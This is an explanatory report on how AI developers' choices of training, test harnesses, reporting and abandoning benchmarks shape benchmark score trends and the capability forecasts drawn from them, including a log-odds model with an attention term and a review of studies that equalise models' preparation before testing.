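# How AI developers' choices of benchmark affect capability trends and forecasts

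## Benchmark trends and the choices of AI developers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adopts a definition in which the tasks and the rule are also supposed to represent some ability, such as mathematics or programming. AI developers (often called labs) publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to compare models. Forecasters use the trend in scores over time to estimate when AI will manage things it cannot do yet. These estimates assume that scores rise because models are becoming more able, and that this will continue at the same pace. But scores also depend on developers' decisions about which abilities to work on, how to test them and which results to show.

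GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, is a simple example of how a benchmark produces a score. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt with instructions on how to answer and sends it to the model. A program then extracts the chosen letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Even for this test, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that four widely used software packages each used a different prompt. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions that spread could be due to chance.

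Tests of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, have more parts that can vary. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the model edits the code of a real software project to fix a fault, and succeeds if the project's own tests then pass. Someone has to choose the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that lets the model open files, issue commands and read the results.

### From scores to dates

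Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from nearly zero to full marks within 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark as a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model's score on a level is the number of moves a fairly good human needed on a first attempt, divided by the number the model needed, squared. If the human took 10 moves and the model 100, the model earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the final score is the average over all the games. At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.50%. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

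| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to dated scores and finding when it reaches a given level. Suppose a forecaster had done this on 9 July 2026 using the first two rows, with the first score dated 100 days earlier, at the end of March. A straight line through them rises about 7.3 points per 100 days and reaches 100% at the end of 2029. Few forecasters would use a straight line, because scores capped at 100% tend to rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. A common alternative is to assume that the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) grow by a constant factor. The odds here grew about 17-fold in 100 days, and at that rate the score would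 pass 95% in mid-January 2027, but GPT-6 passed that level on 2 September 2026.

Two points are far too few for a serious forecast, and one of them, the 7.78%, comes from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by using two settings of its own API, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old context. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair because any customer can use them. Replacing 7.78% with 38.3% in the same calculation moves the 95% mark four months earlier, to mid-September 2026, even though the model is the same. The score in the GPT-6 row also depends on the harness. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses the provider's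 own features. A forecaster who followed only the standard figure would have thought that more than a third of the benchmark remained unsolved.

### Where developers' choices enter

Here, "lab attention" means the effort a developer puts into a benchmark or the kind of task it contains, and its choices to report or drop that benchmark. It affects benchmark trends through what the developer trains for, how it runs the test, what it publishes and what it stops running.

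Training matters most, and outsiders see the least of it. Kaplan (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, describes its two main stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Each task comes with an "environment", a simulated place to work, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a spreadsheet program.

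An environment with a task and a grader has almost the same structure as a benchmark, and some environments are openly modelled on benchmarks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. They compare one example of an environment, a code repository with failing tests, to SWE-bench Verified. They also mention that Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments "based on prominent benchmarks". A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One start-up employee estimated that there are 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarking.

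Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs another company, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that researchers want good scores on release day, ask themselves what training would help, and "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to game anything. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* is harsher, saying that lab teams "inevitably" build training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks and that "Training on the test set is a new art form." Neither gives a measurement, and Sutskever was partly passing on hearsay. Together with the interviews, these accounts make it hard to doubt that labs design training around benchmarks, but they don't show to what extent.

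When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's written reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. It also believes that leading models have been trained, "either incidentally or intentionally", on large numbers of similar puzzles. The colour code is decent evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second, because ARC puzzles have been public since 2019 and the model could have learned the code from ordinary web text during pretraining.

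All of this can happen without contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination can let a model recall answers, but if a model is trained only on thousands of similar questions, a search of its training data would not find the real ones.

The second point of entry is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning used to draw out a model's abilities. METR (2024), which tests models for dangerous abilities, wants a score to represent what people could get a model to do with plausible further work, because the risk depends on that. Weak elicitation therefore understates ability, sometimes badly. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic found that a coding agent with generous computing resources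 solved problems it could not solve under tighter limits. The number of attempts also matters, since a model that can try several times and keep its best answer will outscore one that gets a single try.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers hired by ARC Prize built harnesses around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the 97.1% score reflected the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

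Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A forecaster who relies on announcements can therefore plot trends only for the benchmarks that developers highlighted more than once.

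Developers also stop running tests, often for the good reason that a test is saturated, meaning that top models score so near its practical ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Carbon all score exactly 98.5%, so another run would add no information. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says most benchmarks stay useful for months, while GPQA lasted about two years. But a developer can also drop a test because its models have stopped improving on it or a rival leads. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, and in either case forecasters have to continue the trend line with a different and usually harder test.

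### Three kinds of gain

When developers' attention to a benchmark raises a model's score, the increase may reflect general capability, a domain gain, or a benchmark-specific gain. General capability is the part of a model's ability that raises its scores across many different tasks, whether or not developers worked on those tasks. A domain gain is real improvement at a kind of task, such as coding, that comes from working on that kind of task. A benchmark-specific gain raises the score on one benchmark without improving performance on similar tasks outside it.

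In a hypothetical example, a developer adds thousands of bug-fixing environments to the training of its next model, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 60% to 75%. Someone then collects fresh bugs of equal difficulty from projects not used in the benchmark or the training. On these, the old model scores 60% and the new one 71%, a gain of 11 points instead of 15. The other 4 points are benchmark-specific, perhaps because the model learned the conventions of the projects in SWE-bench. The developer then retrains the new model without the bug-fixing environments, and this version scores 65% on the fresh bugs. So 5 of the original 15 points are general capability, which would have come anyway, and 6 are domain gain. Outsiders can make the first comparison by collecting fresh bugs, but only the developer can make the second, because it requires retraining the model.

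Attention produced 10 of those 15 points, but only 4 of the 10 misstate what the model can do. The other 6 are domain gain, which is real ability, so a customer with a broken program gets it fixed regardless of how the model learned to fix it. For a forecaster, these 6 points still differ from the 5 that attention did not produce, because they depend on the developer continuing to pay for coding practice and are not evidence of progress in other domains, such as chemistry.

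Researchers disagree about how far such gains spread. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, argues in the podcast that unless there was outright cheating, a model that does well on a benchmark can also do similar tasks. Burnham adds that coding agents have proved useful for somewhat more than the tasks in the benchmarks. Sutskever is more struck by the failures, such as a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100. The two views are compatible if only a narrow range of tasks counts as similar, but nobody has a good way to determine how narrow that range is.

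Models that rank highly on one benchmark tend to rank highly on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that this pattern would appear in either of two worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because their customers want all of them.

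The same analysis found a smaller second pattern, barely distinguishable from noise, in which some models do well at agentic tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agentic coding. The evidence is weak, but it is consistent with developers' priorities affecting their models' benchmark scores.

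### A variable that forecasters cannot see

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Forecasting has a further problem, because the attention developers give a target changes over time. Attention that added the same few points to every score would only make the trend line too high, but changing attention can also make its slope wrong. Barber and Denain describe environments that began with mathematics and code and are now spreading to office work such as expense reports and customer records, and one interviewee thought that "math might be shrinking". They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

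The change may already be visible in aggregate scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single measure of model capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have made models more capable generally, or it may have let developers focus on tasks with checkable answers, which make up most benchmarks. The timing is consistent with either explanation, and both could be true.

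To separate general progress from directed effort, a forecaster would need to know what the labs trained on, and labs seldom disclose this. Barber and Denain found that the market for training environments operates "largely behind closed doors". Labs build environments in-house partly to keep their priorities confidential, and the firms that sell environments often do not know how their customers use them. Burnham points out that even when a benchmark is kept secret, a lab may happen to buy an environment that resembles it, which raises the score without outsiders learning why. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation of its own index a "naive forecast". The label is fair because the extrapolation assumes that the mixture of general progress and directed effort behind past scores will keep changing in the same way.

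## How changes in developer effort alter a trend line

Forecasters who combine many benchmarks often borrow a formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind school and psychological tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple version, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, α is high and scores climb quickly once models reach that level. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if α is 1 and 88% if α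 is 2.

Under this formula, the log-odds of the score (the natural logarithm of its odds) equal α(C − D), which is a straight line in C. Steady growth in C therefore makes the log-odds rise steadily, as assumed in the odds-based forecast for ARC-AGI-3.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every capability C and every difficulty D, or if we double every C and D and halve every slope α. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, but what a unit of capability means in practice is still disputed.

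### Adding a term for attention

This formula has no place for a developer's effort on a particular test. Let A be the gain that a model gets on a benchmark from lab attention, in the same units as C:

score = σ(α(C + A − D))

A includes both domain gains and benchmark-specific gains. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the score rose from 60% to 75%, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. If α is 1, growth in C accounts for 0.21 of this increase and growth in A for the other 0.48, of which 0.28 is domain gain and 0.20 is benchmark-specific gain.

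*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI evaluation, has a term similar to A for any predictable gap between a score and a model's underlying quality. A is broader because it also includes real improvement at the kind of task the benchmark tests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists other things that can move a score, including the test version, prompt, computing budget and grading method. These belong in A only where the developer has tuned them to do well on the benchmark.

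With attention included, the log-odds are α(C + A − D). The benchmark's α and D stay fixed, so the slope of the trend line is:

growth of log-odds per year = α × (growth of C per year + growth of A per year)

Developer attention (A) affects the slope of a trend line only through its growth. If every model gets the same boost, the whole line moves up without getting steeper. This cannot be distinguished from an easier benchmark, because adding 0.8 to A has the same effect as subtracting 0.8 from the benchmark's difficulty (D). A forecaster who extends the line gets the right date for that benchmark, although the date is earlier than it would have been without the attention.

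A constant boost leaves the slope of the trend unchanged only when scores are measured in log-odds. Suppose C grows by one unit in a year and α is 1. A score that starts at 10% then rises 13 points, to 23%. With a constant boost of 0.8 in log-odds, the score starts at 20% and rises 20 points, to 40%, because it is on a steeper part of the S-curve. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the percentages would conclude that the benchmark with the boost is improving about 50% faster.

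### An example with changing attention

Suppose scores on three benchmarks with α = 1 start at 10%, and C grows by 1.0 unit a year. The table compares one benchmark that gets no attention with two on which A grows by 0.8 over a single year and then stays constant. The forecasts extend the first year's slope in log-odds.

| | No attention | A grows in year 1 | A grows in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
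| Score at the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Score after 1 year | 23% | 40% | 23% |
| Score after 2 years | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Score after 3 years | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| Forecast of reaching 80%, made after 1 year | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Actual time to reach 80% | 3.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |

A score of 10% is −2.2 in log-odds and 80% is +1.4, so going from 10% to 80% requires a rise of 3.6. If A grows in the first year, the log-odds rise by 1.8 that year, and a forecast that extends this rate predicts a score of 80% after 2.0 years. But only 1.0 of the 1.8 continues in later years. The remaining rise of 1.8 therefore takes another 1.8 years, and the score reaches 80% after 2.8 years, 0.8 years later than forecast.

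If the same attention arrives a year later, the actual time is still 2.8 years, but the forecast is now 0.8 years too late. Attention can therefore make forecasts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. A forecaster who starts plotting a benchmark before developers take an interest in it will tend to underestimate future progress.

A can also shrink, for instance if a developer takes the relevant tasks out of its training mix. If the 0.8 gained in the first year disappeared over the second, the score would rise only from 40% to 45%. This would look like stagnation, even though C was growing as fast as before.

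Real scores are too noisy for such bends to stand out. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted the log-odds version of the basic formula to 4,605 scores from 782 models. Individual scores typically differed from the fitted value by about 0.45 in log-odds. The attention in the example is less than twice that amount, so it would be hard to spot in one model's score on one benchmark even if C were known.

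### Missing scores and abandoned tests

Most benchmark scores are missing from the public record, although the discussion so far has assumed that all are public. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published results for a table of 188 models by 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of it. The results over-represented popular models on popular benchmarks.

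Whether the gaps matter depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish data missing completely at random, data missing for reasons that the recorded data explain, and data missing because of what their values would have been. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies this scheme to tables of model answers, and its examples of completely random gaps include answers lost because the evaluator exceeded a rate limit. A developer that withholds a disappointing score creates a gap of the last kind, which is the hardest to correct because the correction requires the missing evidence.

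Selective reporting can make a trend line too steep or too shallow. Suppose three models come out each year, with log-odds of −1, 0 and 1 in the first year and 0, 1 and 2 in the second, so the true growth is 1.0. If developers publish only scores of 50% or more, they drop the lowest result from the first year and nothing from the second. The published averages are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the apparent growth is half the true figure. If they publish only scores that match or beat that year's average, both yearly averages rise by 0.5 and the slope is correct. If they publish everything in the first year but only the best result in the second, the average goes from 0 to 2, twice the true growth. Like attention, selection biases the slope only when its effect changes over time, and this also applies to publishing the best of several variants of a model.

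Plotting only the best score each year would avoid the problem here, because the top model's score is published in every case. But when new models fail to beat the record and nobody publishes their scores, a line fitted to the records keeps its old slope through a period when nothing improved.

When developers stop reporting a benchmark, its series ends early. If they stop for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the cost of running the test, the estimated slope is less certain but not biased. Dropping a saturated test does little harm and may even help, since errors in the answer key can hold the best models below 100% and flatten the end of the line. If developers drop a test because their models have stopped improving on it, the fitted slope is too steep because the data leaves out the period of slow progress. The slope is too shallow when a new model makes a large jump but its developer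 reports only a harder test, so the jump never enters the series.

The forecaster also has to join the old series to its replacement. Costa compared six models scored on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gap of one unit between models on the old test corresponded to 0.98 on the new one, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16. In percentages, a gap of 10 points corresponded to about 13. For a forecaster working in percentages, changing tests could therefore make progress look nearly a third faster even if it hadn't sped up. Log-odds look much safer, but Costa calculates that a comparison of six models could reliably detect only a mismatch of about 25% or more.

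Predicting missing scores does not remove the bias. Zeng and Papailiopoulos narrowed their table to 84 models and 133 benchmarks and built a program that predicts a model's missing scores from its other results, with a median error of 4.6 points. They tested it by hiding scores that were already public. This is a fair test for scores that are missing because nobody ran the benchmark, but it can't show how well the program predicts scores that developers withheld because they were low.

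### Why one series cannot separate C from A

Even a complete series of accurate scores cannot show how much of a rise came from C and how much from A, because the score depends on their sum. Statisticians call this an identification problem. In the example, the rise from 10% to 40% could come from growth of 1.8 in C alone, from 1.0 in C and 0.8 in A, or from 1.8 in A alone. All three fit the scores perfectly. If A then stops growing while C keeps its pace, the score reaches 80% after 2.0 years in the first case, after 2.8 in the second and never in the third. Retesting the models would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate C from A.

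Many leading models have clustered in the high 80s on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) could not determine whether their abilities had converged or their developers had been optimising toward the same target.

Adding more benchmarks reduces the distortion from developers focusing on some tests more than others, as Anthropic does with agentic coding. *AI Cartography* (2026) accounts for this uneven effort with a statistical model that gives each AI model one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. But if developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once, all the scores rise together, and the statistical model treats the increase as general ability.

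Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that on a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models may be more capable, better prepared for the tests, or both, and Zhu points out that a leaderboard can't supply the comparison needed to tell. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly found that the general ability extracted from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, since they share many of the same influences. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three independent data points.

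### Comparisons that could separate them

Researchers can estimate the growth in A by giving the same models a test that developers have not worked on. If it has the same slope and difficulty as the targeted benchmark, and scores rise from 10% to 23% on it and from 10% to 40% on the targeted one, the difference in log-odds is 0.8, which is the growth in A. Such a test is hard to find. Ho and colleagues count a benchmark as untargeted if none of eight large AI developers has ever reported a score on it. This is a reasonable proxy, but a developer can train on a kind of task without reporting any benchmark that contains it. The comparison also misses any domain gain that reaches the untargeted test.

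Another approach is to give old and new models the same extra training on the kind of task in the benchmark before testing them. This is meant to equalise their preparation, so that it no longer accounts for differences in their scores. It works only if the extra training lets the older models catch up. A new model that has already had a lot of this training should gain little from more of it, while an older model should gain more. If the new model gains as much as the older one, its head start remains.

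Evaluators can also write fresh questions after the models have finished training. Like the fresh bugs in the earlier example, these reveal benchmark-specific gain but not domain gain. They also don't reveal all training on the test task, which uses knowledge of what a benchmark asks for but not its actual questions. This is because practice with a format helps on new questions in the same format.

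Without fresh questions, the nearest substitute is to compare models released before and after a benchmark came out. Zhu planned this test for the ten benchmarks that tie the price study's capability scale together, but seven came out before nearly all the models. A weaker test compared models from different release years that had the same estimated capability. On six of the nine benchmarks where this was possible, scores still differed by release year. Changes in developers' attention to a benchmark would produce this pattern, but so would contamination, and models from different years also differ in other ways.

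Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998). The rise in average capability among the models on sale from January 2025 to July 2026 also stayed about the same, at 1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, but developers may have given the remaining benchmarks attention too, and measuring in standard deviations would hide a distortion that stretched the whole scale. A stable ranking is also not enough to make a trend trustworthy, because slopes depend on the distances between models. Those distances changed enough to halve the estimated effect of capability on price.

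### Does effort in one domain spread to others?

One objection to this scheme is that C and A are not separate. If training a model on mathematics also makes it better at science and coding, then effort aimed at a mathematics benchmark raises general capability, and it seems arbitrary to attribute the result to attention.

The best evidence for this comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025). In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, also raised the mathematics and science scores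 when applied to the same problems. But it lowered the programming score, and the models did worse than before on tests of conversation and following instructions.

Other experiments found less transfer. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, one domain at a time. Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points regardless of the training domain. Logic scores rose by 77 points with logic training, but only 4 to 13 with training in the other domains. Puzzle scores rose by 27 points with puzzle training and less than 4 with any other. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already included plenty of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning brought out that ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly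 reports that mathematics, code and science gained from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables gained little. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training helped on other mathematics tests but left code and science scores flat, which is hard to reconcile with Huan and colleagues' result.

Transfer can fail even within one domain. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined seven open models that other groups had trained to do well on SWE-bench. These models scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they were built from. The researchers also tested them on LiveCodeBench and on three new tasks of writing, completing and repairing code from Django, the software project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified.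 Of the 28 comparisons, 18 showed a decline and 10 an improvement. Many of the changes were small, each came from a single run, and some of the largest drops came from models that no longer followed the required format. Only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tests than it got worse on. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, which fits Huan and colleagues' finding, though it is a single case.

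These experiments all used fairly small models, and most involved narrow training. Leading developers train much larger models on many domains at once, so the amount of transfer could be quite different. Still, the experiments show that the effects of developer effort sometimes spread widely and sometimes hardly spread at all.

The objection is partly right, and the definitions can accommodate it. General capability is defined regardless of its cause, so any part of a gain that spreads widely belongs in C and only the rest belongs in A. But C can still grow unevenly, even when it is measured correctly. Suppose half of the 0.8 in the example spreads to every domain. In the first year, C grows by 1.4 and A by 0.4. The targeted benchmark still reaches 40%, and an untargeted one of equal difficulty rises from 10% to 31%. Extending the untargeted benchmark's trend line gives a forecast of 80%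 at 2.6 years. If the extra effort ends after the first year, C goes back to growing by 1.0 a year and the benchmark reaches 80% at 3.2 years, so the forecast is too early even though no developer worked on that benchmark.

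## Experiments that equalise preparation for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gave 56 open models, old and new, the same task-specific training before testing them. This removed nearly all of the newer models' lead on two popular benchmarks.

The models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the newest date from mid-2024, so they are small and old by current standards. All are base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the later stages that produce a chat assistant. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the leading models of 2026.

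In late 2023, developers' technical reports began to describe practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen and MAP-Neo included instruction data (requests paired with good answers) in pretraining. StableLM 2's developer rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on benchmark performance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard these practices as cheating. They compare them to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers never banned and athletes came to see as a good way to prepare.

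### The lead of the newer models

The researchers divided the models at November 2023. Newer models often used more computing power in training, so a plain comparison of averages would have mixed the effect of compute with the effect of date. They fitted this formula instead:

score = r + b × max(0, log F − f) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing and F is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. Models do no better than guessing below the threshold f, and above it the score rises with log F at the rate b. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic word problems.

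The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards θ was about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones were already better prepared for the tests.

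Larger training runs raised scores in both groups, before and after the fine-tuning. The formula holds compute fixed, so it doesn't measure that improvement. The fine-tuning removed the extra performance that newer models seemed to get from the same compute, which a forecaster might have attributed to better algorithms. The researchers also traced the best score at each level of compute and measured how far newer models had raised it. Equal practice cut that gain to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

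Practice also lowered the compute level at which ability seemed to appear. On MMLU, the older models began to beat random guessing at around 10²² operations without fine-tuning, and at around 6 × 10²⁰ after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The share of variation in scores explained by a straight line in log compute rose from 63% to 95%. An ability that seems to emerge suddenly in large models may therefore appear in much smaller ones that have practised the task.

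### Format practice or memorised answers

Equal fine-tuning can't by itself show what kind of preparation the newer models had. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 344 million parameters, later fine-tuning can overwrite memorised test problems. If the newer models had memorised MMLU answers, the fine-tuning might have removed that advantage too.

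Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups received the same further fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell newer from older models by their compute and GSM8K score. It was right 74% of the time with the original older models but 52.5% of the time with the fine-tuned copies, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Task practice is therefore enough to produce gaps of this size, though these results don't prove that it produced the gaps between the older and newer models.

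The other check used ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual scoring for both does not show the model a list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Scored this way, newer and older models were level. The researchers then put the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, and the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. They also scored MMLU without lettered options, and the newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points.

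A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should have done well under either method. The newer models outperformed older ones only with lettered options, so practice at choosing a letter is the better explanation. A model could in principle have memorised MMLU questions together with their letters, but that would hardly explain the same gap on two benchmarks that evaluators normally score differently. This argument does not apply to GSM8K, which has no answer options. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard whose methods the study copied, said that some instruction-tuning datasets had included GSM8K, so memorised questions may have contributed there.

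The correction worked less well on some harder tests. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points, before and after both received the same fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
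| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the practice data was a poor match, since MMLU-Pro questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They ran no similar test for MATH, so the newer models may really have been better at hard mathematics.

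Even the GSM8K result does not rule out a real advantage for newer models. In a separate causal analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from task practice. The estimate was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. A real advantage a third the size of the original gap would fit the data. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9.

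### Later work on rankings and reasoning models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same correction to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark to test whether the benchmarks would then rank the models more similarly. They measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. A single factor could explain 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70% before.

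This gives some support to Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives most scores, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters. Some of the apparent differences in models' strengths may come from differences in preparation for the tests. But the researchers left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models, so their sample favours tests on which the method works.

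Fine-tuning on worked solutions is an unreliable way to prepare models for reasoning tests. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 worked solutions from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source, so they prepared models with reinforcement learning instead. They first trained each model on a single problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each attempt that matched the model's most common answer to that question.

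Wang and Heckel gave this preparation to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model, and to versions of it that other groups had trained to reason. In published results, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the gap almost vanished. One exception, a version trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Because the models were prepared on the test's own questions, the researchers checked for overfitting by preparing models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

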